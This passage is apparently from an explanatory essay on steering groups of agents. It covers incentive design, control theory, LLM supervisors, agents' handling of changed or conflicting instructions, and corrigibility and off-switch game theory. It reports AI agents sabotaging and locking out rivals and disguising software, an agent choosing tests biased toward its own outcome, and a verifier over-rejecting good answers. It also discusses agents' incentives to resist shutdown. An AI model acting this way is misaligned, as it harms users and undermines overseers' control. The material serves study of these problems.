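The standard example is a game called the stag hunt. Every day, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both go after stag, they catch one and get 4 points each. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 points whatever the other does, and one who goes after stag alone gets nothing.

| | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
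| **Hunter 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria. Both hunters do better if they hunt stag together, but stag is the better choice for each hunter only if the other is more than 75 per cent likely to hunt it too. Two hunters who are used to hunting hare will therefore keep hunting hare.

Suppose both hunters are hunting hare and a controller wants them to hunt stag. A hunter who switches alone loses 3 points, so the controller has to offer each of them more than 3 points a day. If it offers 3.1 and both accept, it pays 6.2 points on the first day. But once both hunt stag, each gets 4 points from the hunt and would lose 1 by going back to hare, so the controller can stop paying. The hunters keep hunting stag after the payments end, which is a useful case of hysteresis.

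The controller can give out fewer points by insuring each hunter against the other choosing hare. It promises 3 points to any hunter who hunts stag while the other hunts hare. It also gives each hunter a bonus of 0.1 for every day spent hunting stag. Stag then gives 3.1 points if the other hunts hare and 4.1 if the other hunts stag, so it beats hare in both cases. If both hunters trust the promise and switch to stag on the same day, the controller gives out only 0.2 points in total.

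The controller can stop paying only because everyone hunting stag is an equilibrium. In Braess's road network, it is not an equilibrium for all the drivers to stay off the free link, so a controller who wanted to keep them off it would have to keep paying or charging them forever.

### Learning without regret

Real agents may take a long time to respond to an offer. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, allow for this by assuming only that the agents have little regret in the long run. An agent's regret is the payoff it would have got from the best single action, repeated in every round, minus the payoff it actually got. After T rounds,

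R(T) = max over actions a of Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ),

where aₜ is the action the agent took in round t and uₜ(a) is what action a would have earned in that round, including any payment on offer. The calculation leaves the other agents' actions as they were. For example, if one hunter goes after hare for ten days while the other goes after stag on nine of them, the first hunter gets 30 points. Hunting stag every day would have brought 36, so the regret is 6.

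A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per round, R(T)/T, shrinks towards zero whatever the other agents do. One common method gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the total points the agent would have earned by always choosing it, then picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. With methods like this, total regret grows no faster than about the square root of T. For example, it might reach 100 points after 10,000 rounds, which is an average of 0.01 points per round.

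Agents can have no regret and still do badly as a group. Two hunters who always hunt hare have no regret, because neither would have gained by hunting stag alone. When Zhang and colleagues simulated learners in a version of the stag hunt, the learners ended up at the worse equilibrium from three of the four starting points shown. With small payments that faded away, they reached the better one.

### Why the average payment can vanish but the total can't stay fixed

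Under the controller's promise, a hunter loses at least 0.1 points by choosing hare on any day. If the hunter's regret after 10,000 days is at most 100 points, the hunter can have chosen hare on at most 1,000 of them. The controller then pays each hunter at most 1,000 points in bonuses and 3,000 in insurance. Over a longer period it can offer a smaller bonus:

| Days | Highest regret | Bonus | Most days on hare | Highest average payment | Highest total payment |
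|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.4 a day | 4,000 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.04 a day | 4 million |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a controller can steer by watching and correcting in any game where all the players move at once, if the target is an equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. If the agents' regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, T, the average payment and the share of rounds spent away from the target both shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/4). The controller has to know the payoffs and a limit on the agents' regret, but not how they learn.

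They also prove that no fixed total budget is enough to steer every group of no-regret learners. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the controller has 100 points to spend. The learners play equilibria for the first 10,000 rounds, which gives them no regret. After that, they stay at the bad equilibrium unless the controller's offers make it worth leaving. When that happens, they switch to actions that earn them more than half a point in payments. The controller can afford this at most 200 times. The learners' regret from these 200 rounds stays within the permitted limit, and they spend the remaining rounds at the bad equilibrium.

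These learners are rather contrived. Most hunters who had discovered that they could hunt stag together would not go back to hare when the payments stopped. The proof rules out a guarantee based on low regret alone. In most of the games that Zhang and colleagues tested with an ordinary learning algorithm, quite small payments brought the players exactly to the target.

### What the controller has to observe

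In the stag hunt, the controller sees every choice. When a game has several moves, it may see only the moves played, not what the agents would have done in situations that never arose. If the controller sees the agents' complete strategies, Zhang and colleagues get the same rates as before. If it sees only the moves played, then for any fixed cap on a single payment, there is a game in which steering to the best equilibrium fails.

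Their counterexample is a stag hunt with many hunters. On most days, one randomly chosen hunter goes out alone and gets half a point for choosing hare or nothing for choosing stag. Occasionally, all the hunters go out and choose in turn. Each gets 1 point if everyone chooses stag, but as soon as someone chooses hare, the hunt ends and nobody gets anything. No hunter knows which kind of day it is.

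The controller could reward hunters for choosing stag when they are alone, but it would have to keep doing so after everyone had switched. To reward only hunters whom the others let down, it has to wait for a group day on which one hunter chooses stag and the next chooses hare. With 20 hunters who all prefer hare, any given hunter is out alone 20 times as often as first in line on a group day. The rare reward therefore has to exceed 10 points to make up for the half-point the hunter loses on each lone day. With more hunters, the reward has to be larger.

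Steering becomes possible again if the cap can rise with the number of rounds, T, but the guarantee is weaker. The average payment shrinks as T^(−1/8), so reducing it tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many when the controller sees everything.

Some targets also require communication. If the target equilibrium requires the agents to choose at random, vanishing payments alone can fail even with two agents and two actions. Zhang and colleagues solve this by letting the controller give each agent private advice. For instance, the dispatcher could toss a coin every morning to decide which van to tell to take the motorway and which to tell to take the coast road. The payments then only have to make it worthwhile to follow the advice.

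### Steering agents whose aims or habits are unknown

So far the controller has known the agents' payoffs. If it doesn't know them, it might try to discover them by slowly raising the payment for hunting stag until a hunter switches. But the switching point depends on the hunter's past as well as their preferences, because a hunter who remembers a bad year of stag hunting may ignore a good offer for months.

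In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) have the controller learn an agent's payoffs by playing against it. The agent tries to maximise its payoff plus the payment, while the controller adjusts the payments to keep that sum as low as possible. They balance when the payments cancel out the agent's preferences. If a driver values the motorway 2 points more than the coast road, the controller eventually offers about 2 points more, on average, for the coast road. The controller can use private signals to study several agents separately, and then steer them even though it didn't know their payoffs at the start.

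The number of rounds this takes grows as a fixed power of the number of possible action combinations. Twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million combinations, so the method suits small groups. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) deals with large populations in which each agent responds to the population's overall behaviour. Its payment methods also work without prior knowledge of the agents' rewards, and the average gap between actual and desired behaviour shrinks to zero.

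Even a controller that observes behaviour perfectly may not learn which outcome is better for the agents. Suppose each hunter got 2 extra points whenever the other hunted hare. Neither would have a reason to behave differently, since the extra points don't depend on one's own choice. But joint hare would now give each hunter 5 points, while joint stag would still give 4. A controller who had learned the game only from the hunters' behaviour couldn't tell it from the original, and might pay them to switch to joint stag, which would now be worse for both.

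Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, question the assumption that agents are no-regret learners. No-regret learning typically requires agents to take their whole history into account, whereas people rely heavily on recent experience. The paper studies agents whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and the rewards on offer. The controller knows the payoffs but not the rule by which the agents update their strategies. It has a list of possible rules, one of which is correct, and it gets only one attempt because it can't reset real agents.

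The controller prepares by simulating every rule on the list. It looks for a plan that, on average across the rules, brings the agents close to the target at a reasonable cost. Each payment in the plan can depend on everything the controller has seen so far. For example, a day's bonus might raise the hunters' chance of choosing stag by either 10 percentage points or 1. After the first payment, the controller would know which, and so whether to continue for days or for months. When the list of rules is long, Huang and colleagues have the controller spend the early rounds exploring and the rest steering.

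This relies on the correct rule being on the list. A controller who has just changed the agents' objectives has particular reason to doubt that it is, because of the Lucas critique.

### The right total with the wrong shares

Many controllers measure only a total, such as a city's electricity use, and send every agent the same signal. In *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles*, Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues (2018) found that this can produce the right total while each agent's share depends on the controller's starting state.

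The problem arises with integral control, a standard engineering method in which the signal depends on a running sum of past errors. If the total stays even slightly too low, this sum keeps growing until the total recovers. Engineers like the method because this removes lasting errors.

In one example, ten agents decide at random in each round whether to use a resource, and the controller wants an average of five users. The agents' probabilities depend on the signal:

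| Signal | Chance of use, agents 1–5 | Chance of use, agents 6–10 | Average number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 | 2% | 98% | 5 |
| Between 1 and 5 | 2% | 3% | 0.25 |
| Well above 5 | 97% | 3% | 5 |

If the controller starts with a high signal, about five agents use the resource, which matches the target, so the signal stays roughly where it is. The same happens if it starts with a low signal, except that the other five agents get the resource. Fioravanti and colleagues simulated the system with the controller's internal state starting at 50 and at −50. The average total was on target, but agent 1's share after 1,000 rounds depended on the starting state. Random errors make the signal wander, so a much longer run might carry it from the low range to the high one, but by then some agents would have gone without the resource for thousands of rounds.

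A system is uniquely ergodic if it settles into the same long-run pattern from every starting point, so that each agent's average share is predictable. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that integral control prevents this under quite ordinary conditions. The conditions are that agents have a finite number of options and choose among them with probabilities that vary continuously with the signal, that the controller measures the total over a fixed number of recent rounds, and that all quantities are rational numbers, as they are in a digital computer. The errors are then multiples of a fixed step, so the controller's running sum of them can only move by whole steps, and two controllers that start half a step apart can never reach the same state.

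This matters to anyone who must guarantee individual agents a certain level of service. A charging company can't guarantee a driver a fair share of electricity if the share depends on a running sum's starting value. Fioravanti and colleagues note that some of their earlier work used this kind of controller to manage emissions from hybrid cars.

Their remedy is a controller whose starting state gradually loses its effect. In the example, they replaced the running sum with one that loses 1 per cent of its value each round. A starting value of 50 then contributes only about 0.3 after 500 rounds, and both starts lead to the same shares. However, the total no longer averages exactly five, because the signal would fade without a lasting error. They prove that such controllers make shares predictable if the effect of the agents' own starting states also fades and every option keeps at least a fixed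 minimum probability. A controller that measures only the total may therefore have to leave a small error in it to give each agent a predictable share.

### When prices chase demand

Feedback can also make a system less steady if agents react strongly to information that is out of date. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models electricity customers who pay a price that changes every few minutes. The grid operator doesn't know how they will respond, so it assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last. It sets the price to the cost of generating one more unit at that level of demand. Customers respond to the price, and their new demand becomes the operator's next forecast.

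The result depends on price elasticity, the percentage change in the amount people buy or produce when the price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose customers are half as responsive as producers and the operator forecasts demand 8 per cent above normal. The high price pushes demand 4 per cent below normal. The operator then sets a low price, which pushes demand 2 per cent above normal, and the swings soon die out. If customers are one and a half times as responsive as producers, the same error pushes demand 12 per cent below normal, then 18 per cent above it, then 27 per cent below.

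Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market settles if the ratio of customers' to producers' elasticity always stays below 1. Some markets with a higher ratio settle too. If the ratio never exceeds θ, where θ is below 1, the volatility caused by random disturbances is at most C/(1 − θ), where C depends on the size of the disturbances. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes this upper limit five times as high. Batteries and smart appliances that help customers respond to prices can therefore make the market less stable.

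Volatility also rises as more of the demand responds to the changing price. In one simulated day, about 93 per cent of demand responded, and volatility was 51 times as high as in a market where nobody responded to the price. In another simulation, about 30 per cent responded and volatility was 2.3 times as high. The two markets also had different costs, but further simulations with the same costs showed the same pattern.

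The operator can reduce the swings by correcting less. Suppose customers are again one and a half times as responsive as producers, but the operator moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest demand. A forecast 8 per cent too high still pushes demand 12 per cent below normal, but the next forecast is only 2 per cent too low, and the one after that is half a per cent too high. But the operator also responds more slowly when demand really has changed.

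In simulations by Roozbehani and colleagues, forecasts based on several past intervals could calm small disturbances when the ratio was as high as about 3, but they no longer stabilised the market from every starting point once it exceeded about 1.05. The model leaves out congested power lines and unpredictable supply. When supply varies a lot, as with wind power, responsive customers might do more good than harm.

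### A trained supervisor for a team of language models

A controller of language-model agents can correct them with words instead of prices. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a separate model to watch a team of agents and step in when it strayed from its task, a problem they call goal drift. For example, an agent whose job is to check answers may keep rejecting good ones because it prioritises certainty over finishing the task.

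The team answered factual questions by searching Wikipedia. A planner divided each question, two searchers looked for evidence, a verifier checked what they found, and a summariser wrote the answer. Before an agent passed on its work, the supervisor could let it through, attach a note for the recipients or send it back with an explanation. All five agents used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the supervisor used the stronger Qwen3-8B.

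The supervisor first takes about 0.3 seconds to judge whether stepping in would affect the final result. It spends about 30 seconds reasoning and writing a response only if it decides to step in. A threshold controls how readily it steps in.

Shen and colleagues trained the supervisor by taking intermediate points from earlier runs and trying four different interventions at each. They let the team finish twice after each intervention and compared the results with runs that had continued without one. The supervisor learned from these comparisons when to step in and what to write, while the team's own model stayed the same.

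The main test used seven sets of questions. Its score, F1, measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Supervisor | Average F1 | Interventions per question | Team's actions per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.49 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, at about 25% of turns | 41.44 | 3.37 | 13.5 |
| Trained, at about 25% of turns | 46.39 | 2.67 | 10.4 |
| Untrained, at every handover | 35.34 | 10.19 | 24.1 |
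| Trained, at every handover | 47.83 | 6.00 | 11.9 |

The untrained supervisor made the team perform worse, and more supervision made it worse still. The team also took more than twice as many actions, which suggests that the supervisor kept sending work back. The trained supervisor raised the average by as much as 5.34 points. Both supervisors used the same underlying model, so adding a stronger model to the team can't alone explain the improvement.

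The gains came mainly from questions that require several pieces of evidence. On one such set, the score rose from 38.8 to 56.9. But on two of the three sets of simpler questions, the team scored lower with the trained supervisor than without one (45.2 versus 48.7, and 43.2 versus 46.0). The average gives a set of 125 questions as much weight as sets of 1,000. If every question counts equally, the gain is about 3.8 points.

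Shen and colleagues compared the method with other forms of supervision only for a single agent. A trained supervisor that stepped in about once per question raised the agent's average score by 6.66 points. A model trained the same way to plan the work in advance raised it by about 3.2 points, and one trained to check the finished answer raised it by about 2.2. The single-agent supervisor also helped agents built on three other models without further training. It is unknown whether the team's supervisor would transfer as well, and all the models in the team experiment were small by the standards of late 2026.

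The supervisor had to bring the team back to its original question, but never had to give it a new goal. All the agents had been working on that question, and training rewarded the supervisor for correct answers to it. If a user changed the question halfway through, the supervisor would also have to deal with evidence that no longer mattered and agents that were still following the old plan.

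## What do language-model agents do when their instructions change or conflict?

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how single agents cope when a user changes the request partway through a task.

### Interrupting one agent

The agents worked on realistic copies of five kinds of website: a forum, a shop, the shop's management system, a map and a site where programmers share code. Zou and colleagues took 165 tasks with known answers from an existing collection. For each task, the model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a faulty version of the request and a later message from the user that fixed it. The message was an addition, which supplied a missing detail, a revision, which corrected a mistake such as the wrong date, or a retraction, which dropped an extra condition. The request and the message together always meant the same as the original task, so the right answer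 didn't change.

Each agent first carried out the faulty request to the end. Zou and colleagues then replayed the first 60 per cent of its actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. An agent that had taken 20 actions, for example, would get the message after the twelfth. They did not reset anything on the website, so a half-completed form stayed half completed.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model got right with the message, calculated from the study's counts. The figure in brackets is for the run without the message, scored against the corrected request.

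| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

All six models clearly used the message. It helped most with revisions, because an agent that isn't told of the mistake will almost always give the wrong answer. It helped less with retractions, because an answer that meets an unnecessary condition is often still right. Zou and colleagues had tried to make every message essential, but Opus 4.5 got 30 per cent of these tasks right without it.

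Even the best model failed nearly half the time. It's unclear how many of these failures the interruption caused, because some of the tasks are difficult even when the request is correct from the start. The comparison run never receives the message, so the test measures how much the message helped rather than how much harm its late arrival caused.

Varying the time of the interruption gives a rough idea of that harm. Opus 4.5 got 47 per cent of the tasks right when the message arrived after 20 per cent of the run, and 57 per cent when it arrived after 80 per cent. Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 47 to 42 per cent. Zou and colleagues conclude that large models can build on their earlier work, while smaller ones are hindered by it. But their results for Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on all five websites at three of the four interruption points. This looks like a copying error, so the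 conclusion about smaller models is doubtful.

After an addition, agents wrote more than in the uninterrupted run but took about the same number of actions. Haiku 4.5 produced 44 per cent more tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model writes) in about as many actions, and Opus 4.5 produced 8 per cent more in one action fewer. Most of Haiku 4.5's extra writing came on tasks that it failed both with and without the message, where it wrote about 2,600 extra tokens per task. Every model took slightly fewer actions after an addition on tasks that it got right both times, which suggests that the models repaired their plans instead of starting again. But after revisions and after retractions, five of the six models produced fewer tokens on average than in the uninterrupted run.

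The study describes a typical mistake. A user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and by how much. The agent opens the map, enters a starting point and requests the route. The user then adds that the journey should start from Randyland, elsewhere in the city. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and reports the time difference for the old route. In the successful run, it changes the starting point and has the map recalculate both routes before answering.

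The failed agent had the right information but kept using a result that depended on the old information. Zou and colleagues give one example of this and don't count how many failures were of this kind. Two studies from autumn 2026, cited in *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026), found that agents made related errors, such as keeping requirements the user had replaced or meeting only part of the new request.

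Agents can find several corrections harder to follow than one. In another test, the first request had three faults, which the user corrected in three separate messages. Opus 4.5 got 42 per cent of the tasks right, compared with 52 to 55 per cent after a single correcting message, though in both cases it had the full correct request by the end. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse after the third message than after the second. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did about as well with three messages as with one. The comparison isn't exact because the first requests differed between the tests.

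All six models date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 probably succeed more often. The experiment also leaves out most of what made the change to the parcel depot difficult, because the user corrects details of a task without replacing its purpose, and no other agent is relying on the old version.

### What happens after "Understood"

Kim and colleagues open their study of agent teams with an example in which two agents are repairing a water network. An authorised message tells them to deliver bottled water instead, while still keeping off a protected route. Agent A receives it and replies, "Understood," but spends its next turn on the repair and doesn't tell agent B. Agent B has lost its connection and carries on with the repair too.

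An observer would see both agents doing the same obsolete work, but they need different help. Sending the message would help B but not A, which already has it. If both agents eventually deliver the water, a record of the final result will not show the problem.

Kim and colleagues therefore record four events separately. An agent receives an update when the message reaches it, acknowledges it by confirming that it has seen the message, and adopts it by changing its own plan. It takes up the new work when it first acts towards the new objective. An agent can stop after any of these steps. In a team, it may also have to forward the message to teammates that haven't received it.

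Kim and colleagues wrote three short histories by hand to show what simpler measures miss. In each one, the team fails, completes none of its required tasks, and has one agent that acknowledged the update. In the first history, that agent continues the old work. In the second, a colleague that never got the message does the old work. In the third, an agent starts the new task but tries to use a forbidden shortcut, and the simulator stops it. A controller who counted only successes, completed tasks and acknowledgements couldn't tell the three apart. The histories show that this confusion is possible, but not how often it happens.

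Kim and colleagues also ran teams of simple scripted programs through 36 situations, which included new goals, a closed road, a forged order and lost connections. Programs that acknowledged updates but neither adopted nor forwarded them succeeded in 12 situations. Programs that adopted updates without forwarding them also succeeded in 12, but their errors were different. The first group did obsolete work 89 times after receiving the update, while in the second group, agents that hadn't received it did obsolete work 375 times. Because Kim and colleagues built these faults into the programs, the counts show that the measurements work, but not how often language models have the same faults.

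The scripted teams also show that the order of the steps matters when time is short. Each agent could do only one thing per turn, so acknowledging an update delayed its other actions. Programs that acknowledged an update, then adopted it, then forwarded it succeeded in 24 of the 36 situations within 18 turns. Programs that forwarded the update first, acknowledged it last and sent fewer duplicates succeeded in 35. With twice as many turns, the totals were 34 and 36. In one failure, the only agent that had adopted the new goal left the team before the other agents received it.

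The experiments with live language models were much smaller. Kim and colleagues built teams of three agents on a small version of Qwen3 and ran each team three times in each of three conditions. When the goal changed, one agent in each team received the update, and none of these agents adopted it or did any of the new work. But the teams also failed all three runs in which nothing changed, so the change can't fully explain the failures. The three runs in each condition were also identical, so as evidence they are closer to one run than three.

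In another condition, the teams received a forged order and no agent obeyed it. The model didn't adopt the genuine order either, so this is weak evidence that it can recognise a forgery.

Short tests of the same model are more revealing, because they show that it could carry out each step but couldn't move on to the next. When Kim and colleagues separately told it to acknowledge a message, adopt a new goal or forward a message, it did so every time. When they told it to do all three in order, it failed all three attempts, acknowledging the message three times in each.

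Kim and colleagues then tried to fix a related fault, in which an agent starts the new work before telling everyone. They gave one live agent extra help, such as a list of its unfinished tasks, and teamed it with two scripted agents. Each version of the live agent faced the same four situations.

| Help for the live agent | Team successes | Updates received | Required work done |
|---|---|---|---|
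| Basic help only | 1 of 4 | 9 of 12 | 33 of 39 units |
| Basic help and a reminder to coordinate | 0 of 4 | 11 of 12 | 31 of 39 units |
| Basic help and advice about routes | 0 of 4 | 11 of 12 | 33 of 39 units |
| Basic help and a rule to tell everyone first | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 39 of 39 units |

The rule blocked the agent from its own work until it had sent the update to both colleagues. In one situation, the agent with only basic help sent its first message a turn earlier than the agent with the rule, but did not get the update to one of its colleagues by the deadline. Measuring the time to the first message would therefore have favoured the wrong agent. With the reminder, the message reached nearly everyone, but there were still no successes.

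Four situations are too few to show that such a rule works in general, and the scripted colleagues always acted on whatever they received. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) reports a similar result with much stronger models. Simulated users each sent their own agent to work on a joint task, such as a group food order. Blocking the agents from placing an order until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than running the task again. In both experiments, the designers required a step that the agents could take but often skipped.

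These tests also give agents little history to deal with. Each agent in Kim and colleagues' three-agent teams remembered only its last four decisions, whereas an agent that has worked for months may have notes and unfinished projects from an old goal. The AI Village, a public experiment run by the research group AI Digest, is closer to that situation. It began with four agents, and the organisers give the group a shared goal. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026) describes how each agent has its own virtual computer and memory files, and how the agents communicate by group chat, email and shared documents.

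An observer there could check whether old notes still guide the agents after the organisers set a new goal. It would be harder to prove that the notes were the cause, because the new goal might be more difficult than the old one and there is no second village with the old goal for comparison.

### Noticing that a teammate has changed course

An agent that misses an update might still learn of it by watching the other agents. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does something like this and tested it in versions of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and do best if they divide the jobs.

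The agent can see where its teammate moves but not which job the teammate has chosen. For each job s on a fixed list, it works out

new probability of s = (old probability of s × chance of the observed moves if the job is s) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all jobs).

Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that its teammate is chopping vegetables, and the only other possibility is washing dishes. The teammate then steps towards the sink, which someone chopping would do 5 per cent of the time and someone washing 80 per cent of the time. The probability of washing rises from 10 per cent to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.045), or 64 per cent.

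If the agent was about to wash dishes, it should now reconsider. Goel and colleagues have it interrupt its job when the teammate's moves would be very unlikely under the old estimate. The agent checks this before updating the estimate, because afterwards a step towards the sink no longer looks surprising. It must also have been confident in the old estimate for some time and not have replanned recently, so that it doesn't react to every stray step. When all these conditions hold, it asks a language model to choose a new job.

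Comparison with ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent, shows why the interruption matters. In the most open kitchen, the two agents identified the teammate's job almost equally well, in 79 and 78 per cent of cases. But when ProAgent identified the job correctly, it still chose or continued an unsuitable job of its own 41 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the new agent. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these error rates were 38 and 28 per cent. In these cases ProAgent, like agent A in the water network, had the information it needed but did not act on it.

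Goel and colleagues also compared several rules for when to interrupt. The table averages their results over the open and ring-shaped kitchens and three groups of teammates. The language model receives the same estimate of the teammate's job in every row.

| When the agent interrupts its own job | Average score | Interruptions per game |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 639 | 0 |
| When the teammate's moves contradict its estimate | 782 | 4 |
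| Every ten steps | 788 | 51 |
| When the teammate finishes a job or holds a relevant item | 745 | 107 |
| When another language model advises it | 794 | 94 |

Scores varied so much from game to game that the score differences between the last four rows mean little. The rows differ more clearly in the number of interruptions, each of which requires a call to a language model. The contradiction rule gets about the same score with less than a tenth as many interruptions. In the earlier calculation about bold and cautious agents, caution became worthwhile once checking took almost no effort. Here the agent checks with a quick calculation and calls the model for a new plan only when it probably needs one.

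Interruptions didn't always help. In the ring-shaped kitchen with teammates who preferred cooking jobs, the agent scored slightly less with them than without them. In a third kitchen, where the two cooks depend closely on each other, the language-model agents hardly scored at all under any rule for when to replan. Agents trained specifically for cooperative play did better than the new agent in most settings, and replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 made little difference overall.

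The teammates in these games were trained programs that switched jobs on their own, without new instructions from an outside controller. The method could in principle help an agent that a controller's message never reached, but only if its teammates had already switched to work it could recognise. Agent B couldn't have learned anything by watching A, because A was still repairing the water network. If the new objective called for a job that wasn't on the agent's list, the agent would mistake it for one that was.

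### Three copies and three orders

When agents have incompatible instructions, following them can cause problems, unlike in the cases so far, where following the latest instruction was right but agents often failed to do it. Anthropic tested this by putting three copies of the same model on the same server and telling each to rewrite a Python program in a different language from the others. None of the copies knew about the others. They worked for four hours, and Anthropic repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

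With every model tested, the agents soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the server and disguised their own software.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by withdrawal if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. Some runs were still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled, including dozens that were unsettled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours. Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's commentary on the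 experiment.

Agents can behave badly in runs that end in a truce. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and later reversed what it had done, and Anthropic counted the result as a truce. A more capable model can lock its rivals out faster, so it may do more damage before it reconsiders, and the final outcomes don't show how much.

Many of the truces were what a controller would hope for. The agents worked out that their orders conflicted and that their colleagues were not hostile, removed their harmful software, apologised and asked a human to decide. In several runs with Mythos 5, however, they settled the matter themselves with a contest over which language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the task their users had set them.

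The instructions in this experiment conflicted from the beginning and never changed, so it shows how agents deal with an existing conflict, but not how they would respond if a controller created one partway through their work. A controller could do so by sending an update that reaches only part of a team. If agent A had switched to delivering water while B continued the repair, and both needed the same lorry, each would have kept the other from carrying out its order. A and B would at least have known that they were colleagues, whereas Anthropic's agents had to discover one another through the damage. The experiment can't show whether telling them at the start would have prevented the fighting.

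It also made the conflict as sharp as possible, since the program could end up in only one language. Paliskara and colleagues looked at milder conflicts, in which several users' agents shared something like a budget or a codebase. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the setting, agents stalled as the team grew, made unsupported claims about other people or overrode other users' requests. In the contest between languages, the losing agents had instead set aside their own users' requests.

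## Does a group of correctable agents stay correctable?

Agent A in the water network didn't carry out its new orders, but it had no reason to resist them. A more capable agent might have a reason to. For example, a routing program whose only goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible will deliver fewer if someone switches it off or tells it to put medicine first, so it has an incentive to prevent both. AI safety researchers have studied how to build an agent without this incentive and, more recently, whether a group of such agents stays correctable.

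### What it takes to be corrigible

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say that a corrigible agent must let its creators correct it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent should repair it or report the fault. It must also preserve its creators' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates new agents.

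Even the shutdown button is difficult to get right. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from finishing its work, and its designers give it 4 points for shutting down when someone presses the button. A press loses it 6 points, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down earns 15 points, it has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. If both earn 10, it has no reason to cause or prevent a press, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues knew of no objective that met all their requirements, including that the agent otherwise do its job as well as it can.

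### Why an unsure agent asks first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explores making the agent unsure of what the human wants. In the game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either approve it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know how good the action is.

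Suppose the action is equally likely to gain the human 10 points or lose them 6. Acting at once gains 2 points on average, and switching off gains none. If the robot waits, a human who knows the action's true value will approve it if it is good and block it if it is bad, which gains 5 points on average. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone.

A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 points gains nothing by waiting, and if the human might wrongly say no, it does better by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is too unsure of what people want is too inefficient to be useful, as Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) note in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of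 the Off-Switch Game*.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly how much uncertainty is enough in one standard case. Let u be the action's value to the human. The agent's belief about u follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human knows u but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

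e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. The agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

When β = 1, the human has a 27 per cent chance of wrongly blocking an action worth 1 point. If σ is also 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects to gain 0.4 points by acting can expect about 0.43 by waiting, so it waits. One that expects to gain 0.55 by acting can expect only about 0.53 by waiting, so it acts. Doubling only σ raises the limit to 2, while doubling only β lowers it to 0.25.

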